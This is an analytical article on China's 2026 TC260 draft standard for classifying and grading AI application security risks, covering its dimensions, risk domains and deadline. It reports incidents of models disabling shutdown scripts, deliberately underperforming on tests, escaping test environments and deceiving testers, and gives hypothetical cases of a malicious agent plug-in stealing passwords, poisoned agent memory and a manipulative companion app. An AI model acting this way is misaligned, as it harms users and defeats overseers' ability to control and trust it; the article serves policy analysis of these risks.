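# China's 2026 draft standard for classifying and grading the security risks of AI applications

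## What the draft standard is and what stage it has reached

On 15 July 2026 the secretariat of TC260, the Chinese committee that drafts national standards on cybersecurity and AI security, published a draft national standard for comment. Its Chinese title is 网络安全技术 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法. China Briefing, a publication of the business consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, translates this as "Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security". The draft describes how to sort AI applications by kind and then give each one a security level, on a five-level scale from low to extraordinarily major. It is intended for the developers and operators of those applications.

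An AI application here means an AI system used in a particular setting to achieve a particular result, as distinct from the model inside it. If one language model powers both a homework helper in a school and a tool that drafts notes in a hospital, those are two applications and could be assigned different risk levels.

One reason for such a method is the large number of AI applications to classify. China Briefing cites more than 5,300 active AI companies in China in 2025 and more than 700 generative AI models registered with the internet regulator by the end of that year, with another 48 services following in March 2026. Since 2021 the regulators have mostly written rules for one technology at a time: recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, then generative AI, and most recently systems that imitate human companions. A comprehensive AI law dropped off the legislative agenda in 2025.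 In China Briefing's view, the draft standard would fill a gap by giving all these applications a common yardstick, to which regulators could later attach requirements for particular sectors. This is an outside interpretation of TC260's purpose, but it fits well with TC260's other work in the same month (described below).

The draft's title and issue date come from its heading, which Mok (2026) reproduces in Chinese in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The main source for the draft's contents is China Briefing's summary. The summary's English wording, including the names of the five levels, is China Briefing's translation, so phrases like "relatively serious" should not be taken as TC260's official English.

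### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, the government's standards-setting body. It also works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which keeps the register of generative AI models.

The link between TC260 and the CAC is easiest to see in another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks that the committee has reissued every year since 2024. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the CAC's social media account carried on the state news agency's website, TC260 prepared version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and one of the CAC's technical centres took part. The two bodies were already cooperating on AI standards by 2020, when the CAC co-wrote the Standardization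 Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020).

Some of the firms that would have to grade their products also help write TC260's guidance on AI application security. The foreword to TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January draft of general principles on the subject, credits Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant Group and two of the largest state banks, along with ministry data centres and testing institutes. The summaries of the classification and grading method do not list its drafters, so it is unclear whether the same firms worked on it. The summaries also do not describe the CAC's role. Based on the committee's other work, it is a reasonable guess that the regulator guided the drafting, but the summaries do not confirm this.

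### Kinds of Chinese standard

Four sorts of document are relevant here. Three of them carry labels that begin with GB, from *guobiao*, "national standard".

| Label | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory national standard | Basic security requirements for AI agents, in preparation |
| GB/T | Recommended national standard | The draft standard, judging by its type |
| GB/Z | National guiding technical document | GB/Z 177-2026, on how intelligent phones, computers and other devices are |
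| TC260-PG | Practice guide from TC260's secretariat | The January 2026 draft of general principles for AI application security |

The draft standard's place in the second row is an inference, based on China Briefing's observation that national standards of this type are generally recommended, meaning that companies may adopt them but they are not binding in themselves. Most of TC260's work on AI falls into the same row. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* reports that, as of early 2025, the committee had published 12 recommended national standards in the field, was working on six more, and had one mandatory standard in development.

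A practice guide is not a national standard of any grade, but the two are easy to confuse because the secretariat issues practice guides and also publishes draft standards for comment. The January foreword describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance on applying them. TC260's guide to AI ethics, released in May 2026, has a similarly modest status. World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of it as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

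### From project to published standard

A Chinese national standard starts as an approved project. A working group then writes the text and releases it as a comment draft (征求意见稿). After the comment period, the drafters revise the text and experts review it. An approval draft (报批稿) then goes to the authorities, who publish the finished standard with a number and an effective date.

Other Chinese standards were at different stages in the summer of 2026. Three days after the draft standard came out, TC260's working group on AI security met at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a self-published news account and so not the most reliable source, reports that members voted on moving six guiding technical documents to the comment stage. Each covers the security of AI applications in one field: broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management or government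 services. The meeting also discussed the mandatory standard on AI agents, which had not reached that stage.

A mandatory standard for automated driving systems, which belongs to the industry ministry and not to TC260, was at a later stage. 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that its approval draft was on public display from 17 to 24 June 2026, with a proposed starting date of 1 July 2027. The ministry was still taking comments at that point.

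The July text of the draft standard on classification and grading is a proposal issued for comment. Revision, review and approval come next, and any of them could change the levels, the criteria or the title.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

The draft standard has several English names, mainly because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". It applies to protection from both burglars (security) and accidental fires (safety).

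Translators inconsistently render the same Chinese word as "safety" or "security". On the bilingual title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is translated as "safety" in the document's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024) uses "safety" in its headline and "security" in the translated name of the standard. For the ethics guide, LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* uses "ethical security", while the World Internet Conference uses "ethics-safety".

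The word "security" in the draft standard can mislead English readers, who will probably associate "application security" with hackers and software flaws. The draft's appendix covers many other risks, including physical harm and ethical problems, many of which English speakers would call safety issues. A "security level" under this method is best understood as a level of overall risk.

The translated titles differ in more than that one word. Mok's title, "Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications", attaches "security" to the classification and grading, while China Briefing's attaches it to the application. Both are defensible readings of the Chinese, but in ordinary English "security classification" suggests marking documents as secret, which is unrelated to the method.

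The full English title of Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* continues "and Artificial Intelligence Applications", which wrongly implies that the standard covers cybersecurity technology as well as AI applications. The opening words of the Chinese title, 网络安全技术 ("cybersecurity technology"), are a series label that TC260 puts in front of many of its titles. The 2024 draft on generative AI services has the same prefix, and an older TC260 draft, *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), has the prefix "Information security technology".

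### Classifying is not grading

The title names two operations. Classification (分类) sorts things into kinds that have no order, while grading (分级) ranks them on a scale.

A set of test results from the same week makes a handy everyday example. China has a scheme that rates how intelligent a consumer device is, from L1, for devices that merely respond, through L2 and L3 to L4, for devices that collaborate with the user. As IT之家's *人工智能终端智能化分级首批测试结果公布* (2026) reports, the testers first separated the products into phones and tablets, computers, and so on. That is classification. Then they gave each product a level. A Huawei phone and a Huawei laptop both came out at L3: different class, same grade. Two phones could just as well share a class and differ in grade. (What this scheme measures is intelligence. A high level there says nothing about danger.)

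The draft standard applies the same two steps to AI applications. It first classifies an application by where it is used, what task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is, then grades it by how likely its risks are and how much damage they would do. Classification informs grading, since it is hard to judge what could go wrong with a system before knowing what it is for. But it does not determine the grade, because two applications used in hospitals can carry very different risks.

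"Classified and graded management" (分类分级管理) was a stock phrase of Chinese AI policy before TC260's draft. In *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, 郭 and 冯 (2026) trace it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the CAC published in October 2023. The initiative called for testing and assessing AI by risk level and for managing it by class and grade. 郭 and 冯 want a similar system for AI in schools, with thresholds that vary with the risks of each setting. The draft standard provides a procedure for classification and grading, which the 2023 initiative lacked.

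### When the comment period ends

The published deadline for comments is probably wrong by a year.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give the comment deadline as 13 September 2027. China Briefing calls the 14-month window unusually long and takes its length as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. But counted from 15 July 2026, the window would be 425 days, which is an odd length to choose and two days short of 14 months. A 60-day window would end on 13 September 2026, and no other obvious length explains that day and month.

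TC260's earlier comment periods support the same conclusion. When the committee released its draft national standard on generative AI services in 2024, Geopolitechs reported it on 24 May and gave 22 July as the last day for comments, 59 days later. The committee allows much less time for practice guides. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026) records a two-week window, from 29 July to 12 August 2026. One earlier national standard is weak evidence of the committee's usual practice, but a 425-day window would be about seven times as long as the one for that standard.

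However, two publications give the year as 2027. Their agreement adds no support for that date if one copied the other, or if both took it from a notice in which TC260 had mistyped the year. The original notice would settle part of this, but neither publication reproduces it. On balance, 13 September 2026 seems much more likely, though not certain.

The difference matters because China Briefing advised companies to take part in the consultation before the 2027 deadline. If the deadline was in 2026, a company that relied on the later date may have missed its chance to comment. On 5 December 2026, the consultation would already have been closed for 12 weeks, rather than having nine months left.

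Digital Policy Alert listed the draft standard as "in consultation" in August 2026, which is consistent with either deadline. Whether TC260 has since issued a revised or final version is unconfirmed as of early December 2026. On 14 September, the day after the earlier possible deadline, the committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has an appendix on grading AI risks. The framework is a separate publication, not the final version of the draft standard.

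## How an application is classified: scenario, task and intelligence capability

The draft standard classifies an application by its scenario, its task and its intelligence capability (how capable and autonomous it is). China Briefing, the source for this list, gives examples of the first two but not the third. Mok describes the draft's main content as a series of classification steps, so companies would presumably work through the three dimensions in a set order.

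Other TC260 documents provide some of the missing detail. The most useful is the January 2026 draft of general principles for AI application security, which refers companies to a national classification and grading standard with the same five levels.

### Why the unit is the application

TC260 takes its definition of "AI application", given in the glossary of the general principles, from ISO/IEC 5339, an international standard with guidelines for AI applications. Translated from the Chinese, the definition is a use of AI with functional characteristics, which operates in a stakeholder's scenario to achieve an intended result. The same code used in a different setting or for a different purpose is therefore a different application.

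The glossary has a separate entry for foundation models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. According to a note in that entry, a single foundation model can be part of many applications.

Suppose a company sells access to a model that can process text and images but sometimes makes confident factual errors. A bank uses it to answer customers' questions, a hospital uses it to suggest diagnoses to doctors, and a logistics firm uses it to direct robots around a warehouse. The same weakness could give a bank customer the wrong fee, lead a doctor to miss a tumour, or send a robot into an aisle where someone is standing. One rating for the model would be too strict for the bank or too lax for the hospital. The model's developer may not even know that the logistics firm is using it for robots.

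The definition is less helpful on where one application ends and the next begins. A bank's phone app might contain both a chatbot and a tool that screens loan requests. Their purposes differ, which suggests two applications. The bank would also have a reason to prefer that answer. Under the highest-level rule, the most serious applicable result sets the level of the whole application, so a combined application would take on the level of its riskier part. But if the chatbot passes customers' answers to the screening tool, classifying them separately would hide that connection.

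### Scenario

Scenario covers the sector and the specific setting within it. China Briefing gives finance, healthcare, education and public services as examples, so the draft's list of sectors may be longer. According to 每日新闻摘录, TC260's working group is preparing security documents for six fields, which include close equivalents of all four sectors.

The sector is usually easy to establish, because the operator's licence, its contract with the supplier and the people who use the system mostly indicate the same one. The setting is harder to establish because sectors are broad. Education, for example, includes both tools that mark exams and tools that suggest warm-up games for lessons. 郭 and 冯 count six core settings for AI in basic education alone: classroom teaching, personalised learning, assessment, teacher training, pupils' all-round development and the management of education.

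An application is harder to classify when the operator's business and the activity belong to different sectors. A bank that screens job applicants with AI is a financial firm doing recruitment. A chatbot that sells health insurance could go under finance or healthcare. It is unclear whether the draft classifies by operator or by activity. The activity seems a better guide to what could go wrong, since a supermarket's AI could reject an applicant unfairly just as easily as a bank's.

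The choice of sector could affect which requirements an application must meet. In June 2026 the state news agency's website and a government research institute published a security guide for AI assistants, with extra requirements for some sectors. As 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) reports, a person must review any operation on funds in finance, while in healthcare the assistant's advice may not replace a licensed doctor. Health insurance could plausibly fall under either requirement, or both.

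### Task

China Briefing names content generation, decision support and autonomous control as types of task. A natural way to tell them apart is by what happens to the output. If people only read, watch or listen to it, the task is content generation; if they use it to choose between options, the task is decision support; and if it goes straight to a machine that acts on it, the task is autonomous control. A company could check which type applies by tracing a few outputs to their effects.

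The distinction matters partly because different tasks call for different tests. In the general principles, TC260 sets out three groups:

- For applications that generate content, testers check the protections against illegal, misleading or inaccurate output, and against tampering.
- For applications that control physical devices, they check that the device avoids unplanned collisions and does not shake violently or keep stalling.
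- For applications that involve major decisions, they check whether the system's reasoning is open to explanation, whether its decisions hold up when someone interferes with the input, and whether it contains hidden backdoors.

These groups roughly match the three task types, but some cases fit neither list well. For example, a system that automatically refuses loan applications controls no physical device, and it does not support a person's decision because no person makes one. It would count as autonomous control if "control" extends to software and records, or the draft may have another type for it, since China Briefing presents its list as examples.

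The distinction between content generation and decision support is also unclear. A summary of a patient's file is content, but if the doctor reads only the summary, anything it omits won't inform the treatment.

### Intelligence capability

Intelligence capability is the hardest dimension to define. China Briefing describes it as the degree of capability and autonomy, but these are different qualities. A program that spots tumours better than most radiologists may do nothing until a doctor opens a file, while a crude sorting machine can run all night without anyone approving its actions. It is unclear whether the draft scores the two qualities separately or together, and China Briefing does not list the levels on the scale.

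Evidence of capability would come mainly from test results. For autonomy, a company could list the actions the system can take without approval, the tools and accounts it can reach, and how long it can work before a person looks at the results. TC260's definition of an agent, also in the general principles, helps mark the upper end of the scale. An agent can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal by itself, and it can generally remember, plan and use tools.

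Two other Chinese scales from 2026 measure different things, so they do not fill the gap. The device standard GB/Z 177-2026 applies only to hardware, from earbuds to car cockpits (CGTN, 2026). The June guide for AI assistants has levels L1 to L5, which 新华网 explains describe how well protected the assistant is. An L5 assistant can withstand advanced and persistent attacks. The names of the top three levels (autonomous, collaborative and self-governing) sound like degrees of autonomy, but the levels do not measure it.

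Some experimental evidence suggests that people find autonomy difficult to classify. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, tested four classification frameworks for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. More than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications of AI systems. They judged a system's impact consistently but struggled with its autonomy under every framework. They also did better on where a system was deployed than on its technical characteristics. People classified autonomy more accurately when the levels had descriptive names ("perception", "decision" and "action") than when they were labelled low, medium and high.

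The participants used other frameworks and worked from written descriptions, whereas a developer can inspect its own system. Even so, the results suggest that companies will agree more often about an application's scenario than about its intelligence capability, and that the draft's capability categories will work better if they describe what a system does.

### Three applications classified

The bank, the hospital and the logistics firm from the earlier example can now classify their applications. These classifications are illustrations, not examples from the draft, and TC260 might classify the cases differently.

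| Application | Scenario | Task | Intelligence capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's customer-service chatbot | Finance; enquiries from the public | Content generation | Capable, with little autonomy |
| Hospital's diagnostic support tool | Healthcare; diagnosis | Decision support | Capable, with little autonomy in most functions |
| Agent that directs warehouse robots | Logistics; a closed site with workers | Autonomous control | Capable and highly autonomous |

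A bank runs the chatbot for its customers, so the sector is finance and the setting is public enquiries. The chatbot explains fees and opening hours in replies that customers read, so its task is content generation. The bank should first check whether it can also recommend loans, which would be supporting a customer's decision, or freeze cards or move money, which would be control. This example assumes it can do none of these. The underlying model is capable, but the chatbot's autonomy is low because it only replies to messages and changes nothing in the bank's systems.

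The diagnostic tool's sector is healthcare and its setting is diagnosis, which distinguishes it from a tool that books medical appointments. It provides decision support by reading scans and notes and proposing possible diagnoses, from which a doctor chooses. This fits TC260's draft guide for healthcare, under which physicians remain the decision-makers, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports. The tool's autonomy is low as long as nothing enters the patient's record without a doctor's signature.

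But suppose the tool also sorts the unread scans and puts the urgent-looking ones first. No doctor approves the order, and a patient the tool wrongly ranks last could wait for hours. The tool acts by itself in this one function, so the hospital should record it separately from the diagnostic advice.

The warehouse agent's scenario is hard to classify by sector because logistics is not among China Briefing's example sectors or TC260's six fields. The setting, a closed site with heavy machines and some workers, is clearer. The agent's task is autonomous control because it sends instructions directly to the robots. It tracks their positions, plans their routes and issues orders all day without approval, so it has high autonomy and matches TC260's definition of an agent.

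The logistics firm should probably classify the agent and its robots as one application, because assessing each robot separately would miss the risk of a fault spreading between them. In version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 names smart warehousing among the settings where robots work in groups, and warns that one robot's failure or a flaw in how the robots coordinate can spread through the whole group.

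In the general principles, TC260 asks for an easy manual way to shut down systems that interact with people in physical space. An emergency stop makes the warehouse safer by letting a worker interrupt the agent. It does not make the agent much less autonomous, because it does not require anyone to review the agent's decisions beforehand.

None of these classifications fixes a security level, for which TC260's other guidance also considers the scale of use.

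### Cases that are hard to classify

A general-purpose assistant has no fixed scenario. Someone might use the same phone assistant for homework, a tax return and advice about chest pain. If the draft classifies the assistant by the company's stated purpose, the company could call it an office tool and ignore its medical uses. Classifying it by every possible use would mean treating nearly every such assistant like a medical device.

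The Australian government's *Classification system for AI use* lets a public agency select several usage patterns and several domains for one use case "where they meaningfully apply". This is a sensible compromise, and a Chinese operator could do something similar by listing the uses it can reasonably foresee and checking the list against what people actually ask. Under the highest-level rule, though, the most dangerous use on the list could set the level for all the others.

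An operator can also narrow the scenario. The general principles include keeping output within the scope of the business, so a bank could make its chatbot decline medical questions. This does not help with an assistant marketed as able to answer anything. In CSET's experiment, classifications varied more when the description did not include a specific use, so companies may well classify such assistants differently from one another.

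Suppose the hospital's doctors accept 995 of an advisory tool's next 1,000 suggestions. The tool might then be making the decisions in practice, even though the doctors are still formally responsible for making them.

The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether the tool only supports decisions, because doctors would also accept nearly every suggestion from a tool that was nearly always right. Better evidence would be how long they spend on each case, whether they look at the scan before they see the suggestion, and whether they notice wrong suggestions that a tester has planted. If they miss most of the planted errors, "decision support" no longer describes the tool accurately.

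It is unclear whether the draft classifies applications by formal responsibility or by actual behaviour. The Australian classification avoids this problem by putting AI that makes a decision in the same category as AI that will "substantially and directly inform" one. TC260's tests for major decisions have a similar effect, since they apply to any application involving such a decision, whoever formally makes it. There is a good argument for the draft to do the same, because otherwise a company could get a milder classification by adding a person who clicks "approve".

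**An agent that gains new tools after launch.** If the bank connects its chatbot to the payments system six months after launch, the chatbot can move money, even though its model, name and customers are the same. The old classification is then wrong, because the chatbot's task has expanded from content generation to control and its autonomy may have risen as well.

TC260 expects the security design to be reassessed after a marked change in an application's scenario, intelligence level or scale. Deciding what counts as marked is difficult. Adding access to payments clearly counts, and adding access to a calendar probably does not. A long series of small additions is harder to judge, because each might look trivial by itself. A tool's supplier can also add functions without the operator noticing.

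The safest approach is to classify an agent by everything it has permission to do, including actions it rarely takes. An unused permission can still cause harm. TC260's framework lists excessive authorisation and attackers hijacking the tools an agent calls among the risks of agents. This approach would also give the operator a list of permissions to compare with the original classification whenever the agent gains a new one.

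### Dangers that belong to the model

The most obvious objection to classifying applications is that some dangers come with the model, whatever anyone uses it for.

TC260's own guidance supports this. The framework has a category for risks inherent in the technology, separate from those that arise in its application. It warns that models may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers or hide their real abilities. It also cites industry reports of incidents in which models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. In other reported incidents, models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the last case, there was arguably no application to classify, because the model was still being tested.

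Models that anyone can download present a related problem, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Criminals who run a downloaded model themselves are also unlikely to classify it first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI as growing concerns in version 2.0 of the framework.

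A third difficulty is that harm can add up across applications. If 1,000 companies build products on a model with the same hidden backdoor, each might correctly conclude that little damage would result if its own product failed. But if all 1,000 failed at once, the damage could be very serious.

The draft's intelligence dimension partly addresses this. A more capable or more autonomous model should change the application's classification, even if the scenario and task stay the same. The general principles also direct companies to identify risks inherent in the technology before they grade an application, so a logistics firm that knows its model sometimes ignores orders to stop would have to take this into account.

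China is also working separately on testing models. On 13 July 2026, two days before the draft standard appeared, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for large models. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will assess generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and cover 31 specific risks. Testers will combine human oversight with automated methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. They will look for false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. The same research centre is among the drafters of TC260's general principles, so there is some overlap between the people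 working on models and those working on applications.

It makes sense to test the model as well as classify the application. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾堃, 张钰歆 and colleagues, 2026) traces the risks of large language models to their internal complexity and their interactions with the outside world, and proposes a governance method that addresses both. Tests of the model alone would not reveal that someone has connected it to robots. Classifying only the application leaves each operator to discover the model's flaws, which a small logistics firm is poorly placed to do.

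Part of the objection still holds. The benchmark's six headings do not clearly include a model's ability to hack other systems or resist shutdown, although these may be among the 31 risks. Neither Chen nor China Briefing mentions a link between the benchmark and the draft standard, so a model could do badly in the tests without changing how the products that use it are classified. Neither scheme appears to make anyone responsible for adding up the risk across many small applications.

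## The five domains of risk the draft standard lists

Once a company has classified an application, it has to identify its risks. The draft standard has an appendix for this that lists risks in detail in five domains. China Briefing names the domains as "cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics", but does not give the risks listed under each.

The best guide to the missing lists is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading risks ten days after it released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. In the general principles, TC260 names version 2.0 as the reference for identifying an application's risks. Any account of the domains based on the framework is a reconstruction, and the draft's lists may differ.

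### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Judging by the commas in China Briefing's list, the fourth domain appears to be "cognition and derivative risks" and the fifth ethics, but the five names may be divided differently. Derivative risks (衍生风险) are AI's indirect effects on society and the environment, such as job losses or heavy electricity use.

The framework suggests a different division, with cognition as one domain and "derivative risks and ethics" as another. Version 2.0 includes ethical concerns in its derivative category, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and version 3.0 also counts AI's impact on ethical norms as derivative. A translator could easily misplace an "and" in such a list. The English table of contents of version 3.0 translates 衍生 as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Still, China Briefing's division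 is somewhat more likely, because its punctuation is the only direct evidence.

Two other names are unclear. "Information" could mean the data an application holds or the content it produces. Sheehan and Singer quote the phrase "information content risks" when discussing version 2.0, which suggests the second meaning. "The physical world" may be too narrow a translation, because the equivalent heading in the English text of version 1.0 is "real-world risks" and covers threats to people's property and the use of AI in crime.

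### How the list grew out of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. It sorts the application risks into four groups, which are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. The draft's domains appear to be based on these groups. The draft seems to split cyberspace into cyber systems and information, and to take derivative risks from version 2.0 of the framework.

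| Version | Main categories | What TC260 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent, application | The original list |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | Derivative risks as a category; more on open-source models, jobs and weapons knowledge |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | Separate headings for agents, embodied AI (robots and other AI with a body) and AI's impact on cybersecurity |

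SESEC dates the derivative category to version 2.0, as does the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places it in version 1.0, but the text of that version has no such category. The confusion is understandable because TC260 had already listed some of the same risks in 2024, when it put the disruption of traditional industries and of attitudes to employment under ethics.

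The inherent category has no obvious counterpart among the draft's five domains, probably because it groups risks by their source, while the domains group them by where the harm occurs. A company would therefore have to work out in which domains each weakness in its model could cause harm.

### Cyber systems

This domain most likely covers harm to computers, networks and the data on them. In version 1.0, TC260 listed AI that helps attackers find software flaws, crack passwords and write phishing emails. It also listed employees typing confidential information into an AI service, and security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it.

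Agents have opened another route for attack. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, singled out OpenClaw, an agent that became hugely popular early in the year and can run commands directly on its user's computer. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports Wang's warning that an attacker could use such agents to break into a network, and that many of their plug-ins are unsafe.

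Suppose an accountant installs an agent of this kind and adds a plug-in that an attacker wrote. The plug-in contains instructions for the agent to search the firm's shared drive for passwords and send them to an outside address. The agent has all the accountant's permissions, so it can do this without bypassing any of the firm's security controls.

### Information

If "information" means content, this domain covers what an application presents to people. TC260's list in version 1.0 includes false information, biased content, leaks of private details and infringement of other people's rights. It also includes cases where people can't tell whether they are dealing with an AI or where content came from. TC260 says such content can threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security", among other things.

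For example, an AI tool that summarises local news could merge two stories and report a food-poisoning outbreak at the wrong restaurant. If other sites copied the summary, the restaurant could lose most of its customers before anyone corrected it.

### The physical world

The clearest cases here involve machines. In version 3.0, TC260 explains that a robot's sensors can fail because an attacker jams them or feeds them false signals, or simply because something blocks them or the light suddenly changes. If someone opens a loading door and lets sunlight into a warehouse, a robot might misjudge where a worker is standing and drive into them.

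If the draft follows TC260's framework, a text-only application such as a research assistant could carry a serious risk in this domain. The real-world risks in version 1.0 of the framework include chatbots that teach criminal techniques and AI that lets non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 covers weapons in more detail and includes a warning that terrorists could obtain the relevant knowledge through systems that look up documents as they answer.

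### Cognition

Cognitive risk is the risk that AI will change how people think, what they believe or whom they trust, in ways that harm them or others. This domain is the most open to dispute, because someone has to decide which changes count as harm.

TC260 listed two cognitive risks in version 1.0. The first is the "information cocoon", in which a service learns what each person likes and shows them more of it, so they see less and less of anything else. The second is "cognitive warfare", which includes spreading fake news, interfering in another country's affairs and using social media bots to steer public debate.

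Emotional dependence is a natural third risk. Suppose an operator tunes a companion app to keep people talking as long as possible. A widower talks to it every evening, and whenever he mentions visiting his daughter, the app tells him how lonely it will be without him. After a few months he rarely sees her. The app has manipulated him and left him worse off, even though it hasn't lied about any fact or broken into any system.

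It is unclear which domain of the draft covers emotional dependence. China Daily quotes a passage on how human-like products can make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour. TC260 describes this as a social and ethical risk. Version 3.0 also lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of robots that provide care or companionship. If the draft's fourth domain combines cognition with derivative risks, dependence would fit there.

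TC260 may be interested in how AI affects people's minds because it wants to protect users from manipulation, dependence and other harms, or largely because it wants to control what the public reads and believes.

A researcher surnamed Wang, quoted by China Daily, comes closest to the user-protection reading. He says the section on derivative risks goes beyond the familiar "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. China Daily is a state newspaper, so it probably presents the framework favourably. But the passage on emotional dependence supports his point, since a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot has little to do with politics. Version 1.0 also gives some support, because TC260's countermeasures for cognitive risks include strict measures against abusive profiling of users' identities, preferences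 and mindsets.

Sheehan and Singer give the main evidence for the content-control reading. They argue that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary, and they think this is unlikely to change. They wrote in 2025 about the framework and Chinese regulation in general, not about the draft's cognition domain.

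Other official statements support this. In its general principles, TC260 asks operators of services that can spread public opinion to employ human monitors in numbers that match the scale of the service. Wang Lihong, the CAC official, complained in September that certain countries were using their advantage in training data for "values infiltration", Jiemian reports.

A single document can have both aims. In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services, which cover products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. According to their opening article, the measures are meant to safeguard national security and the public interest and to protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations.

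The two readings lead to different conclusions about a chatbot that gives millions of people an accurate account of a politically sensitive event. The chatbot poses little cognitive risk if the purpose is to protect users, because it leaves them better informed, but it poses a large risk, which grows with its audience, if the purpose is to control content. The content-control reading better describes what regulators have made binding so far, while the user-protection reading explains much of what TC260 has added to its guidance since 2024. A company grading a popular chatbot in China would be unwise to assume that only user protection matters.

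### Derivative risks and ethics

Derivative risks tend to come from many applications together. If one call centre replaces 50 staff with a chatbot, the effect on national employment is negligible, but if every call centre does the same, it could be large. In version 2.0, TC260 warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour and of people losing the ability to learn, research and create independently. Neither is easy to attribute to one product, so it is hard to see how an individual company would grade such risks.

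Ethical risks are often easier to trace to an application. TC260's main example in version 1.0 is AI that analyses people's behaviour and social or economic status, sorts them into groups and treats some groups worse. For example, a car insurer's pricing tool might charge all customers from one province more because they make slightly more claims on average. Even if the tool works as designed and its data is accurate, a careful driver from that province pays more because of other people's accidents.

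LexisNexis reports that the draft of TC260's separate ethics guide covered AI's relationships with humans, society and nature. These topics are broad enough to overlap with nearly everything in the derivative category, which is another reason to doubt that the draft standard clearly separates ethical risks from derivative ones.

### Loss of control

Loss of control was already a concern in version 1.0, though China Briefing describes it as one that TC260 added in version 2.0. The last ethical risk listed in version 1.0 is that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

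The danger now seems nearer and more concrete. In 2024 TC260 placed it "in the future". In version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 put human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI and suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Version 3.0 covers the subject across the whole taxonomy, with models that resist shutdown as an inherent risk, agents that launch cyberattacks unprompted as an application risk, and an escape from human control as a derivative risk. In the preface, TC260 also notes that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement and asks whether its development could outrun human foresight and control.

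The draft standard probably lists loss of control somewhere, since both earlier versions of the framework cover it, but China Briefing does not confirm this. It could fall under ethics if the drafters followed version 1.0, or under derivative risks if they followed the later version.

Loss of control would fit awkwardly in a list meant for individual applications. A bank could reasonably treat the risk as remote for a chatbot that only replies to messages, but not for an agent with access to payments, email and the bank's servers.

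### What came after the July draft

Version 3.0 appeared two months after the draft standard, so the draft could not have cited it. But the same people may have worked on both, and some of the new material in version 3.0 develops older ideas.

**Agents.** TC260 had already defined agents in version 2.0. Version 3.0 breaks down their risks in more detail, into identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an attacker could plant a false bank account number in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent might send a supplier's payment to that account weeks later.

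The draft's physical-world domain should cover a robot hitting someone. It is less clear whether the domain covers everything TC260 now lists for embodied AI, such as a care robot overstepping a patient's physical boundaries, or an accident where nobody can establish who was responsible.

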